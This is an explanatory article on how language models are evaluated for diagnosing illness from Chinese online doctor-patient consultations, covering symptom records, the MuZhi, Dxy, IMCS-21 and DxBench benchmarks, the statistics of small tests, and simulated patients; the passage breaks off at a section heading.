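# Testing how well language models diagnose from doctor-patient dialogue: symptom extraction, implicit symptoms and department routing

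## From a consultation to a symptom record: the task and its terms

Automatic diagnosis means using a computer to identify a patient's illness from what the patient reports. Much of the research uses written consultations from Chinese health websites, where a patient describes a problem and a doctor replies with questions and may then name a disease. Researchers reduce each consultation to a short record of symptoms, hide the diagnosis, and count how often a program correctly predicts it. Since 2023 that program has often been a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which learns from very large amounts of text to produce new text.

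Two small benchmarks (fixed sets of test cases with a scoring rule) were long the standard. MuZhi, from 2018, has 142 test cases and covers four childhood diseases in its original version, MuZhi-4. Dxy, from 2019, has 104 test cases and covers five diseases. In *CoD, Towards an Interpretable Medical Agent using Chain of Diagnosis*, Chen, Gui and colleagues (2024) judged both too limited and added DxBench, which has 1,148 cases and covers 461 diseases. All three depend on reducing a conversation to a symptom record.

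### One consultation and its record

In an invented example, a 46-year-old man writes to an online clinic that for two weeks he has had a burning feeling behind the breastbone and a cough that wakes him at night. When the doctor asks about other symptoms, he says that sour liquid comes up into his mouth, mostly after dinner, and that climbing stairs does not bring on the burning. The doctor also asks whether he has lost weight, but he can't tell because he owns no scales. The doctor writes that this looks like acid reflux and sends him to gastroenterology, the department for the digestive tract.

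| In the consultation | In the record | Kind of entry | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burning behind the breastbone | Heartburn | Explicit symptom | Has it |
| Cough that wakes him at night | Cough | Explicit symptom | Has it |
| Sour liquid in the mouth after dinner | Acid regurgitation | Implicit symptom | Has it |
| No burning on the stairs | Chest pain on exertion | Implicit symptom | Does not have it |
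| Cannot tell whether he has lost weight | Weight loss | Implicit symptom | Uncertain |
| Referral | Gastroenterology | Department | |
| "Looks like acid reflux" | Gastro-oesophageal reflux disease | Reference diagnosis | |

The terms "explicit" and "implicit" come from *Task-oriented Dialogue System for Automatic Diagnosis* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2018), which introduced MuZhi and which later papers cite under Wei's name. An explicit symptom is one the patient states in the opening self-report. An implicit symptom comes up only later, usually because the doctor asks. The term "implicit" is a little misleading, since the man simply hadn't mentioned his regurgitation at first, and nothing about it was hidden or inferred.

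Each symptom is recorded with a status, such as confirmed or denied, and even a denied symptom can help with diagnosis. In *DxFormer*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022) trained a simple statistical classifier on an enlarged four-disease version of MuZhi. It diagnosed 64.6% of cases correctly from explicit symptoms alone. Adding only the implicit symptoms that patients had denied raised this to 69.3%, and adding only the confirmed ones raised it to 69.8%. On Dxy, the denied symptoms added only about two percentage points, compared with about sixteen for the confirmed ones.

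"Uncertain" can cover two situations. The man without scales was asked a question he could not answer, and he was never asked about fever. In the set-up of Liu and colleagues, a question about fever would get the reply "not sure", since the record has no entry for it. In a newer test, from *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026), the reply would be "no", because any symptom missing from the stored profile counts as absent. This is probably harmless for the reflux patient, but if a doctor forgot to ask a feverish patient about fever, the yes-or-no rule would give the model false information.

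The middle column of the table shows the result of normalisation, which replaces the patient's words with a standard medical term. For MuZhi, medical experts linked each phrase to the closest concept in SNOMED CT, an international dictionary of clinical terms, so that "have loose bowels" became diarrhoea and a temperature between 37.5 and 37.7 became low-grade fever. Records of this kind have no field for the man's age, the two weeks, the nights or the dinners. The department is an optional field. It would give a model no useful information in MuZhi or Dxy, which each cover a single department, but the DxBench cases are spread across fifteen departments.

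### The task and three ways of testing it

A record consists of a set of explicit symptoms S_exp, a set of implicit symptoms S_imp, and a reference diagnosis d. In Chen and colleagues' definition of the task, the model receives S_exp and a candidate list D of diseases. It may make n inquiries, each about one symptom, where n cannot exceed a fixed limit L, and then it names a disease from D. The aim is to diagnose as accurately as possible within this limit. Open-ended diagnosis has no candidate list.

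Suppose that for the reflux patient, D contains reflux disease, stable angina and chronic bronchitis, and L is 5. The model is given heartburn and cough, which fit reflux but don't rule out the other two. It might ask about regurgitation and get a yes, then ask about pain on exertion and get a no, and stop with n = 2.

Stopping early is valuable because few patients will sit through a hundred questions. Kao, Tang and Chang (2018), in *Context-Aware Symptom Checking for Disease Diagnosis Using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, account for this with a discount factor γ, a number below 1. A correct diagnosis earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and each further question multiplies the eventual reward by γ. The expected reward is therefore the probability of being right if the model names a disease now, and γ times the accuracy it can expect afterwards if it asks one question first. If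 γ is 0.95, for example, a model that is 70% sure should ask only if it expects the answer to raise its accuracy above 0.70/0.95, or about 74%.

Researchers use the same records in three kinds of test:

- In the full-record test the model gets S_exp and S_imp together and diagnoses at once.
- In the explicit-only test it gets S_exp and may ask nothing, so n = 0.
- In the interactive test it starts from S_exp and has to find the rest by asking. A patient simulator, which is a program or another language model with access to the stored case, supplies the answers.

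The model therefore gets five symptoms for the reflux patient in the full-record test and two in the explicit-only test. In the interactive test, the number depends on the questions it asks. Scores from different kinds of test are not interchangeable, even on the same benchmark. On MuZhi-4, Liu and colleagues got 59% from a classifier that saw explicit symptoms only, 65% from an interactive system, and 71% from the same classifier on the full record.

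These tasks all differ from diagnosis from a complete text. *MIMIC-SR-ICD11* (2025) separates datasets for symptom inquiry, including MuZhi, from datasets in which a system reads an entire note or consultation and then predicts the disease. The full-record test falls between the two, because the system asks no questions but also doesn't see the patient's own wording.

### Where the task came from

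Programs that diagnose from symptoms go back to the 1970s, and the early ones needed experts to write their rules, as Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) recount in *"My nose is running." "Are you also coughing?"*. In 2016 Tang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns from rewards. At each step their system either asked about one more symptom or named a disease. It consisted of eleven models, one for each part of the body. Kao and colleagues, who had helped to build it, report that it ranked the right disease first out of 73 for 48% of simulated patients. The first symptom determined which model ran the whole conversation, so a misleading first symptom could rule out the right disease. Kao and colleagues' 2018 system added a master model that picks a body part before each question.

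Liu and colleagues applied the method to real consultations. Their agent earned 44 points for a correct diagnosis and lost 22 for a failure and 1 for every turn, with a limit of 22 turns. After training on 568 MuZhi cases, it reached the 65% already mentioned. An agent with hand-written rules reached 23%, and one that acted at random reached 6%. The trained agent could ask about only 67 symptoms, because the team had dropped every symptom that occurred fewer than ten times.

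Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) argued in *Diaformer* that a reward based on the final diagnosis is a poor way to train a model to ask good questions. They used a Transformer, the network design that also underlies current language models, and trained it to generate the symptoms the doctor had uncovered one after another, like words in a sentence, and to predict the disease from them. Because implicit symptoms have no inherent order, they shuffled the symptoms during training, among other measures, so that the model would not learn to ask in one fixed sequence. Training on MuZhi took two minutes, compared with 82 for the 2018 agent on the same hardware.

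All of these systems work from closed lists, so with N symptoms and M diseases there are only N + M possible moves. *Large Language Models Perform Diagnostic Reasoning* (Wu, Chen and Chen, 2023) let a language model ask questions in ordinary sentences, with no fixed symptom list. In principle the model could also name any disease, though its instructions still listed possible diagnoses. A year later Chen and colleagues ran GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and other models of the time on MuZhi, Dxy and DxBench without training them on any of these datasets. Those models are long out of date, but the form of the test is still used. The 2026 framework with the yes-or-no rule, which covers 40 diseases, also hides some symptoms and lets the system ask about them, but it chooses them at random rather than hiding the ones a patient failed to mention.

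### Accuracy, recall and the number of questions

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model names the reference diagnosis. Whether an accuracy is good depends on the number of candidate diagnoses. Random guessing would score 25% on MuZhi-4 and 20% on Dxy. It would score 33% on DxBench, because each case lists only three candidates, although the dataset covers 461 diseases.

Top-k accuracy is more lenient because the reference diagnosis only needs to be among the model's first k answers. It suits open-ended diagnosis, where a doctor would also keep several possibilities in mind. *SymptomAI* (2026), for instance, reports a top-5 accuracy of 81.6% and a top-10 accuracy of 90.0% for Google's Gemini on published case reports. The measure is uninformative when k is as large as the list of candidates. On DxBench, any model that ranked all three candidates would have a top-3 accuracy of 100%.

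In the interactive test, symptom recall is the share of the implicit symptoms that the model's questions uncover. The model that asked the reflux patient about regurgitation and exertion, and then stopped, found two of three, or 67%. Recall can be combined across cases in two ways. The formula in *DxFormer* divides the total number of implicit symptoms found in all cases by the total number present, while Liu and colleagues, in 2022, describe an average of each patient's proportion. If one patient has a single implicit symptom, which the model finds, and another has nine, of which it finds three, the first method gives 4 out of 10, or 40%, and the second gives 67%.

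The number of inquiries is usually an average over cases, and it depends heavily on the limit on questions per case. That limit was 20 in the main Diaformer experiments, 10 for DxFormer and 5 in the DxBench work. Because the limits differed, Chen and colleagues declined to compare DxFormer with Diaformer. The limit's effect on accuracy varies by benchmark. When Chen and colleagues raised Diaformer's limit on MuZhi from 5 to 20, the average number of questions rose from 5.0 to 15.3 and symptom recall from 47% to 75%, but accuracy rose only from 72.2% to 74.2%. On Dxy, the same change raised accuracy by about six points.

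### How much a small test can tell

Are two points on MuZhi worth anything? Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the cases in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of possible cases. A different draw would have given a somewhat different score. For answers that are simply right or wrong, the standard error of an accuracy p measured on N cases is

√( p(1 − p) / N )

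and 1.96 times this figure, on either side of the score, gives the usual 95% interval. For a model that scores 60%:

| Benchmark | Test cases | 95% margin | Worth of one case |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZhi-4 | 142 | about ±8 points | 0.7 points |
| Dxy | 104 | about ±9 points | 1.0 point |
| DxBench | 1,148 | about ±3 points | 0.1 points |

A score of 60% on MuZhi-4 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 52% to 68%. Diaformer's two-point difference amounts to three cases. Even the step from 59% to 65% in the 2018 results is smaller than the margin of error on either number. The margins for the two small sets are probably too narrow, because *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the standard method for calculating them usually understates the uncertainty, often badly, when a test has fewer than a few hundred cases.

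Many papers print a "±" next to their scores, but it often doesn't measure the uncertainty from the choice of test cases. The standard error of 1.3 points for Diaformer on MuZhi reflects five repetitions of the experiment on the same 142 cases. Each repetition also contributed its best result on the test set, which raises the average. The formula above gives a standard error of 3.7 points for the choice of cases. Variation between runs can also be large for language models, which choose their words partly at random. According to *evalci* (2026), one model's scores on two runs of the same test can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Running every case several times and averaging the results reduces this variation, but not the uncertainty from having few cases.

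With a limit of five questions on MuZhi-4, Chen and colleagues measured 64.8% for Claude 3 Opus and 57.7% for GPT-4, a gap of 7.1 points or ten cases. Both models faced the same patients, some of whom are hard for every model. A paired comparison looks at the difference case by case, which cancels out this shared difficulty. In Miller's formula, pairing reduces the variance of the gap by twice the covariance of the two sets of scores, divided by the number of cases. If the models had faced different patients, the margin of error on the gap would be about 11 points, too wide to show which model is better. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends pairing as a general rule, since it requires nothing extra and makes real differences easier to detect.

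McNemar's test, described in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), is the standard paired method for right-or-wrong answers. It uses only the cases that exactly one model got right. If b is the number that only Claude got right and c the number that only GPT-4 got right, the test statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Here b − c is 10. If the models disagreed on 14 cases, split 12 to 2, the statistic would be 7.1 and the lead would be significant. If they disagreed on 50, split 30 to 20, it would be 2.0, and the lead could easily be due to chance. Both splits give the same two percentages, so testing the lead requires the case-by-case answers.

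## The case for testing models on symptom records from real consultations

Researchers could test a diagnostic program on hospital records, exam questions or invented patients. The MuZhi, Dxy and DxBench papers together give a reason against each of these sources, and those reasons make up most of the case for using online consultations.

### The alternatives to online consultations

Liu and colleagues turned to a health website in 2018, partly because gathering hospital records for many diseases is very expensive. These records combine admission notes, test results, vital signs and images that staff collect over the course of treatment. An online consultation already exists as text, often with a diagnosis.

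Exam questions are inexpensive, and a program can mark them. But Chen and colleagues, who built DxBench, object that medical exam question sets such as MedQA leave out the sequence of decisions in a consultation. An exam question presents the relevant findings all at once, so the candidate never has to decide what to ask next. A symptom record is just as easy to mark, and it separates the symptoms the patient volunteered from those that came up later.

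Invented patients are even easier to produce. Many come from SymCat, a database that links 801 diseases to 474 symptoms. *NeuralSympCheck* (2022) describes how a program picks a disease, decides at random and separately for each symptom whether the patient has it, and then splits the symptoms into explicit and implicit ones. One of the datasets Chen and colleagues used to test Diaformer contains 30,000 such patients with 90 diseases, the ten most common in each of nine specialties.

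Because the program draws each symptom separately, the symptoms are independent once it has picked a disease. Suppose 40% of children with some stomach illness vomit and 40% refuse food. The program will give both symptoms to 16% of its patients with that illness. If the real children who vomit are nearly always the ones who refuse food, the true figure is close to 40%.

Real parents also give less orderly answers than a program does. In an example MuZhi consultation from Liu and colleagues, a parent reports phlegm and watery diarrhoea. When the doctor asks whether the baby often chokes on milk, the parent replies that the baby sometimes vomits it.

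Liu and colleagues dismissed simulated data as unable to reflect real patients, as did Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2019) in *End-to-End Knowledge-Routed Relational Dialogue System for Automatic Diagnosis*, which introduced Dxy. Neither team measured the difference, but Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) later did in *Beyond Direct Diagnosis*. They counted an average of 2.36 explicit symptoms per case across three datasets from real consultations, compared with 1.00 in the SymCat-based set. They conclude that real patients describe their complaints more specifically, and they leave synthetic data out of their experiments.

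The gap is real but smaller than the 2.36 figure suggests. That figure matches an unweighted average over the training and test sets of the three datasets, whose individual averages range from 1.7 to 3.1. Weighting by the number of cases lowers it to about 1.9. The average of exactly 1.00 almost certainly comes from a rule in the program that generated the patients, which its designers could have changed.

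Designers also set the symptom counts when a language model writes the cases. To train their own diagnostic model, the DxBench team had GPT-4 write 48,020 synthetic cases, five for each disease. The team asked for two cases with one main symptom, two cases with two main symptoms, and one case with more than three. Every case had to include two to four implicit symptoms and be a typical example of the disease. A model that did well on such cases might still fail on atypical ones, and the team used real consultations for the test.

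### Cheap scoring and shared cases

Scoring a model on symptom records takes almost no effort, whereas whole conversations need human judges. Xu and colleagues recruited three people with medical training to talk to three systems about the 104 Dxy test cases and rate each conversation from 1 to 5 on the validity of the diagnosis, the relevance of the questions and fluency. Few teams could repeat that for every new model.

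Fixed records also let researchers test systems built years apart on the same patients. The DxBench team could compare the 2018 agent with Claude 3 Opus on 142 MuZhi cases. The conditions still differed, because the older systems had trained on MuZhi and questioned a rule-based simulator, while the language models had no such training and questioned GPT-4 playing the patient.

Reducing a consultation to symptoms is easier to defend because symptoms are much of what online doctors and patients discuss. *A Benchmark for Automatic Medical Consultation System* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) found that symptoms made up 58% of all the medical terms in a large annotated set of paediatric consultations. The rest were drugs, examinations and procedures. Annotators who summarised the same consultations left the past medical history field empty about 60% of the time, because the conversation hardly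 touched on it. So a record without a medical history often omits information the online doctor didn't have either. The DxFormer team still lists the restriction to symptoms as a limitation of its work, and says a diagnosis should also take into account examinations, past illnesses and the patient's surroundings.

### MuZhi and Dxy

The MuZhi consultations come from the paediatric section of Baidu Muzhi Doctor, a Chinese consultation website. Liu and colleagues chose four illnesses: infantile diarrhoea (200 cases), bronchitis (200), upper respiratory infection (160) and functional dyspepsia, a form of indigestion (150). Three annotators, one of them with a medical background, marked the symptom phrases and noted whether the child had each symptom. At least two worked on every record, and a third settled disagreements. The online doctor's diagnosis serves as the reference.

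To measure agreement between annotators, the team used Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of items on which two annotators agree and p_e the share on which they would agree by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Kappa was 0.71 for the opening self-reports and 0.67 for the conversations, so symptoms were a little harder to mark consistently in the back-and-forth of a dialogue.

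The annotators found 144 different symptoms, which the team cut to 67 (later papers count 66). According to *Knowledge Grounded Conversational Symptom Detection with Graph Memory Networks* (2021), the average case has 2.35 explicit and 3.26 implicit symptoms. On average, parents of children with dyspepsia mentioned 1.7 symptoms at the start, while parents of children with bronchitis mentioned 2.9.

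"MuZhi-4" has since become the name of several datasets, so scores reported under that name are not always comparable. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Automatic Disease Diagnosis* (2020) extended the original 710 cases to 1,490 with the same four illnesses. The version in the DxFormer experiments has 1,733 cases and 230 symptoms. Wang and colleagues, for example, describe MuZhi-4 as the original set with 142 test cases, but their results table lists DxFormer's 74.3% on the 1,733-case version next to Diaformer's 74.2% on the original.

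Xu and colleagues built Dxy because the public version of MuZhi contained only finished records. They wanted to train a system that could also read patients' sentences, so they kept the original self-reports and conversations. They collected 527 cases from dxy.com, another Chinese health website, with between 100 and 122 cases each of allergic rhinitis, upper respiratory infection, pneumonia, hand-foot-and-mouth disease and childhood diarrhoea. Four annotators with a medical background marked the symptoms and mapped them to 41 standard terms. The dataset has 423 cases for training and 104 for testing.

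The website assigned the Dxy diagnoses automatically. Xu and colleagues do not explain how, which leaves open whether a doctor chose each one.

### IMCS-21, also known as MuZhi-10

IMCS-21, the large paediatric set mentioned above, takes its consultations from the same website as MuZhi but covers ten conditions: bronchitis, fever, diarrhoea, upper respiratory infection, dyspepsia, colds, cough, jaundice, constipation and bronchopneumonia. The team removed incomplete records and very short dialogues, which left 4,116 consultations with an average of 40 messages each. Wei Chen, the first author, also led the DxFormer work, while Junying Chen led the work on Diaformer and DxBench.

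Medical students annotated the dialogues, again with two people per dialogue and a third to settle differences. Kappa was 0.83 for marking medical terms and 0.93 for deciding whether the patient had a symptom, which suggests more consistent annotation than in MuZhi. The students could also mark a symptom as uncertain. The average conversation, excluding the self-report, contains 4.0 symptoms the child has, 1.6 the child does not have and 1.0 that remain uncertain. A program that collected every symptom word would therefore list many symptoms that nobody had confirmed the child had.

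The reference diagnosis is the disease category that came with the consultation. IMCS-21 provides a partial check on it, because the students wrote down a diagnosis without seeing that category. In 84.7% of their reports, the diagnosis contained the name of the recorded disease or its key terms. The figure was 98.1% for jaundice but only 65.6% for colds, which are hard to tell apart from the other respiratory conditions on the list. This agreement gives the labels some support, but the students read the whole conversation, including anything the doctor said about the diagnosis, so it does not show that the symptoms alone would have been enough. The check could also understate agreement, because it relied on matching text and would have missed a correct diagnosis in different words.

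Patients' initial self-reports contain about 65% of the recorded symptoms in Dxy, 42% in the original MuZhi and 20% in IMCS-21. A model that is not allowed to ask questions therefore has most of the recorded symptoms in Dxy but only a small share in IMCS-21.

Later papers often call the IMCS-21 data MuZhi-10, and they do not all split it the same way. Chen and colleagues use 2,472 cases for training, 833 for development (choosing settings before the final test) and 811 for testing. Wang and colleagues use 3,704 for training and 412 for testing.

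Researchers still use these consultations to test language models. *BRIDGE* (2025), a collection of tests on real clinical text, includes IMCS data for tasks such as recognising symptoms and writing a medical report. *DocCHA* (2025) translated 100 IMCS-21 consultations and 120 Dxy cases into English to test an interactive diagnosis system. The standard Dxy test set has 104 cases, so at least 16 of the 120 must have come from outside it. Including them does little harm if the system never trained on Dxy, but its score is not comparable with scores on the standard test set.

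### DxBench, step by step

MuZhi, Dxy and IMCS-21 together cover fewer than twenty diseases, nearly all common childhood illnesses. DxBench was an attempt to test diagnosis across medicine. It is built from *MedDialog*, a dataset that He, Chen and colleagues (2020) collected from haodf.com, a platform where patients consult doctors and book appointments. The Chinese consultations date from 2010 to 2020 and cover 172 specialties in 29 broad groups. The paper gives their number as 1.1 million in the text but 3.4 million in a table, and later papers that use the dataset, such as *MidMed* (2023), repeat the larger figure.

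Most of these consultations are short. By the smaller count, the average conversation has fewer than three turns, with consecutive messages from one person counted as a single turn. The patient takes only about one of those turns, in addition to writing the description at the start. Doctors therefore have little chance to ask about symptoms and get answers, so only a minority of the consultations can yield a detailed record.

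Chen and colleagues went from MedDialog to DxBench in five steps:

1. They selected 3,121 cases with a clear dialogue and a definite diagnosis.
2. GPT-4 turned each case into a symptom record.
3. They removed cases whose disease was missing from their own database of 9,604 diseases, and cases with too little information about symptoms. This left 1,429.
4. They checked by hand whether the extracted symptoms were accurate and complete, and kept 1,148 cases.
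5. For each case, a search program from their own diagnostic model picked two related diseases, which serve as the wrong options beside the reference diagnosis.

The finished records contain 5,038 different symptoms. DxBench averages two or three cases for each of its 461 diseases, too few to show whether a model is good at diagnosing any particular one. It also has no training set, so the team did not run the older systems on it. FreedomIntelligence's *DxBench* release is public and free to reuse, comes in Chinese and English, and is under two megabytes.

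Chen and colleagues sorted the cases by the department responsible for diagnosing the disease, so each case's department label follows from the reference diagnosis and may differ from the department the patient consulted. The number of cases per department ranges from 27 in infectious diseases and immunology to 121 in dermatology and venereology, so scores for single departments are rough. For a model that scores 60%, the 95% margin from the formula in the previous section is about ±9 points with 121 cases and about ±18 points with 27.

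| | MuZhi-4 (original) | Dxy | IMCS-21 / MuZhi-10 | DxBench | SymCat-based set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Baidu Muzhi Doctor | dxy.com | Baidu Muzhi Doctor | haodf.com, through MedDialog | Symptom database |
| Specialty | Paediatrics | One department | Paediatrics | 15 departments | 9 specialties |
| Diseases | 4 | 5 | 10 | 461 | 90 |
| Symptoms | 66 | 41 | 331 | 5,038 | 266 |
| Training cases | 568 | 423 | 2,472 (plus 833 for development) | None | 24,000 |
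| Test cases | 142 | 104 | 811 | 1,148 | 6,000 |
| Explicit symptoms per case | 2.4 | 3.1 | 1.7 | – | 1.0 |
| Implicit symptoms per case | 3.3 | 1.7 | 6.6 | – | 2.6 |
| Who extracted the symptoms | Three annotators, one with a medical background | Four annotators with a medical background | Medical students | GPT-4, with a manual check | Nobody; a program drew them |
| Who supplied the diagnosis | Online doctor | Website, automatically | Category on the consultation | Online doctor | The program, before it drew the symptoms |

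### What the filters remove

Requiring a clear dialogue and a definite diagnosis excludes patients whom the doctor sent for tests or left with several possibilities. Such cases are common in MedDialog because the field for the doctor's diagnosis is optional. Even a completed field can be hard to interpret. In the sample consultation that He and colleagues print, a parent asks about a baby with red, itchy corners of the eyes. The doctor suggests blepharitis, an inflammation of the eyelid margin, and says the photograph is not very clear. Later the doctor considers either a stye or blepharitis, but the closing summary in the Chinese original gives only a stye, as an "initial impression". That might pass for a definite diagnosis with someone who hadn't read the whole conversation, which probably doesn't support one. The appendix on how DxBench was built gives no rule for such cases, nor the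 number of consultations the team screened to find its 3,121.

The third step removed 1,692 of those 3,121 cases, more than half. Some had a disease that was not among the database's 9,604 entries, probably because it was rare or the diagnosis was worded unusually. Others had too few symptoms. Chen and colleagues do not report how many cases each rule removed, but the second rule excludes patients who write little, and a real service has many such patients. It may also exclude patients who relied on a photograph. Dermatology is the largest department in DxBench, yet its records contain only symptoms described in words.

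The manual check removed another 281 cases, or 20% of those left. If GPT-4 made more mistakes on rambling or ambiguous conversations, the check will have removed more of these conversations and left DxBench with patients who express themselves clearly.

Most of these effects should make the test easier than real practice, but the filtering must also have removed some easy cases. When a doctor recognises an illness from the first message and asks nothing, the record has no implicit symptoms and may be excluded for insufficient information. Chen and colleagues did not compare the patients they kept with those they removed, so the size of the overall effect is unknown.

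They still had a good reason to filter. They describe MedDialog as chaotic, and a test case is of little use if nobody knows the answer or the record contains too little information to find it. Other teams have made similar choices. *MidMed*, for instance, kept only conversations of more than four messages because its team found that shorter ones were usually of poor quality.

Suppose that two models score 80% and 70% on cases with enough information for a diagnosis, and that both can only guess among three options on the rest. If 40% of the cases lack enough information, the first model will score 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 33%, or about 61%, and the second about 55%. Filtering out those cases widens the gap from six points to ten, which makes the better model easier to identify with the same number of cases. But if the cases patients send to the clinic resemble the unfiltered set, that model will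 be right about 61% of the time, and the 80% from the filtered test will greatly overstate its accuracy.

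## The case for making the model ask its own questions

The reflux patient volunteered only heartburn and a cough. The other three symptoms are in his record because a doctor asked about regurgitation, exertion and weight, and a model that receives the full record benefits from those questions. Even the symptom he denied is a hint, because the entry for chest pain on exertion shows that the doctor was considering a heart problem. Researchers who object to fixed records for this reason want the model to start from the opening complaint and find the other symptoms by asking its own questions.

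In *Hx2Dx*, Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues (2026) distinguish gathering evidence from drawing a conclusion, and argue that a completed case tests only the ability to draw a conclusion. They also cite research suggesting that the patient's history alone establishes the diagnosis in most cases. A model that asks poor questions would miss much of that history.

*MTDiag* (Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) gives an example based on a published case. A patient reports a headache that has lasted about three weeks. One examiner asks about a tender scalp, pain when chewing and changes in vision, learns that the patient has all three, and diagnoses giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness if untreated. Another suspects migraine or tension, asks about stress, screen time, hydration and family history, and diagnoses a tension headache. The second examiner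 is anchoring, or asking only about what would confirm a first guess. If both examiners had started with a full record that listed the scalp, jaw and vision symptoms, the difference in how they question patients might never have shown.

### How an interactive test runs

Hx2Dx Arena, the benchmark that Ravenda and colleagues built, stores each case in four parts:

c = (x₀, S, R, d*)

Here x₀ is a one-sentence referral with the patient's age, sex and complaint. S is a script of what the patient could plausibly report, R lists the examination and test results from the original case, and d* is the reference diagnosis. The tested model sees only x₀. On each turn it can ask the patient a question, request a test or give a final diagnosis. One language model plays the patient and answers from S. Another looks up each requested test in R and returns the documented result, or replies that the test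 is unavailable. After 50 turns the tested model must give a final diagnosis, and a grader compares its answer with d*.

An evaluation on symptom records is a smaller version of this. The explicit symptoms take the place of x₀, and the model has to find the implicit symptoms but cannot request medical tests.

The rule for ending a conversation can affect the score. In CRAFT-MD, a test that Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025) introduced in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, the conversation ends when the model gives a final diagnosis or writes a message without a question mark. *ClinDEF* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) counts a conversation as a failure if it reaches 15 turns without a diagnosis. A cautious model that keeps asking questions would get no credit in ClinDEF, while Hx2Dx Arena would force it to guess.

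The cases also differ. CRAFT-MD mostly uses exam questions, and Hx2Dx Arena uses case reports that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 1992 and 2026. Some of the tested models may have been trained on these texts. Tang and colleagues avoid this problem by generating new patients from a database of diseases and symptoms for each test, though they accept that real cases remain the gold standard. Fifteen models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly diagnosed between 48.3% and 72.9% of these patients.

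### Simulated patients and the symptoms nobody recorded

Every stored case is incomplete. Nobody asked the reflux patient whether food sticks when he swallows, but a model might reasonably ask, and the simulator has to reply. The main simulator designs differ in how they handle questions the case doesn't answer.

The simplest simulator is a lookup, like the one Liu and colleagues used for MuZhi. The version Chen and colleagues used for DxFormer returns the recorded status of a symptom, or "unknown" if the symptom is not among the implicit ones. This adds no false information, but it makes the original doctor's questions the standard for good questions. In training, DxFormer earns 2.5 points for asking about an implicit symptom in the record and loses 0.5 for any other question. It also gains a point if the symptom occurs with the patient's disease anywhere in the training cases, and loses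 a point if it does not. A sensible question that the doctor happened not to ask can therefore earn 0.5 points, compared with 3.5 for one that the doctor did ask. The lookup also leaks a little information, because the model can infer from a "no" instead of an "unknown" that the symptom came up in the consultation.

A lookup works only with a fixed list of symptoms. In IMCS-21, that list has 331 entries and the average case has 6.6 implicit symptoms, so a question about a randomly chosen symptom would get an informative answer only about 2% of the time.

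Language models ask questions in their own words, which a lookup cannot match to its entries. Chen and colleagues, who built DxBench, had GPT-4 play the patient and let it answer only "yes" or "no" so that it would not give away information. A patient limited to these answers cannot say "I don't know" or add detail. When asked about choking on milk, the MuZhi parent said that the baby sometimes vomits it. Under this rule the parent would have had to say "no", and the vomiting would have gone unmentioned.

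If the simulator treats "not recorded" as "no", the tested model receives false evidence. Suppose a symptom occurs in 60% of patients with disease A and 20% of patients with disease B, and the model considers the two equally likely. A genuine "no" lowers the probability of A from 50% to

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8) = 33%

The model will make the same adjustment if the simulator says "no" only because the doctor never asked. After two such answers about separate symptoms with the same frequencies, the probability of A falls to 20%. If the patient has A, a model that asks many questions can do worse than one that asks none.

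The DxBench simulator could also wrongly confirm a symptom, because its instructions include the sentence "Your actual disease is", followed by the reference diagnosis. If a model asks a patient with reflux about trouble swallowing, GPT-4 might answer "yes" because people with reflux often have it. Limiting GPT-4 to one-word answers stops it from naming the disease, but it can still answer as a textbook patient would.

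*Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (Zhu, Li and Mao, 2026) offers indirect evidence on how much this matters. It had five simulators produce laboratory results for emergency patients, with and without the final diagnosis in their instructions, and measured how well classifiers trained on real results could recover the diagnosis from the simulated ones. Including the diagnosis made a difference of at most 1.4 percentage points. The general-purpose language models kept only 16% to 62% of the diagnostic signal in real results, so they made the evidence weaker than it should have been. These findings may not apply to answers about symptoms, since guessing whether a reflux patient has trouble swallowing may be easier for a simulator than inventing a blood count that points to the diagnosis.

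Free conversation is the most natural design. The simulated patient in CRAFT-MD is given a written case description and told to use everyday language, answer in one sentence, reveal only what is asked and invent nothing. Dermatologists checked 180 of its conversations and found almost no errors when the case description covered the question, and relevant, complete answers 94% of the time. Incomplete answers mostly followed messages with several questions. When the case description did not cover the question, the simulator sometimes said the information was unavailable and sometimes denied the symptom. Johri and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the tested models look worse than they are.

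A simulated patient who talks freely can also reveal too much. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026), on psychiatric assessment, lists unprompted oversharing as a documented problem with simulated patients. If one open question brings out half the script, the test is again nearly the same as giving the model the full record, and it favours models that ask few questions. Ravenda and colleagues instruct their patient to be concise for this reason.

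Invented details seem to be uncommon. In *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026), a language model judged 96.6% of 8,210 medical details from simulated patients to be accurate, 1.1% inaccurate and 2.3% unsupported by the patient's profile. Human annotators found that the unsupported details were mostly passing mentions of common medicines or minor symptoms such as a headache, though an invented headache could matter a good deal in a case of giant cell arteritis. Small error rates also add up over a conversation. In *VeriSim* (2026), human evaluators found at least one invented symptom or contradiction in 6.7% of conversations.

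Two senior physicians checked 32 simulated consultations for *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) and found the patients' statements highly consistent with the source records and clinically plausible. But an accurate simulator can still be a poor imitation of a patient. *Baichuan-M2* (2025) criticises widely used simulators for behaving like static databases and leaving out the withheld information, emotions and cultural barriers found in real consultations.

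### How much accuracy models lose in conversation

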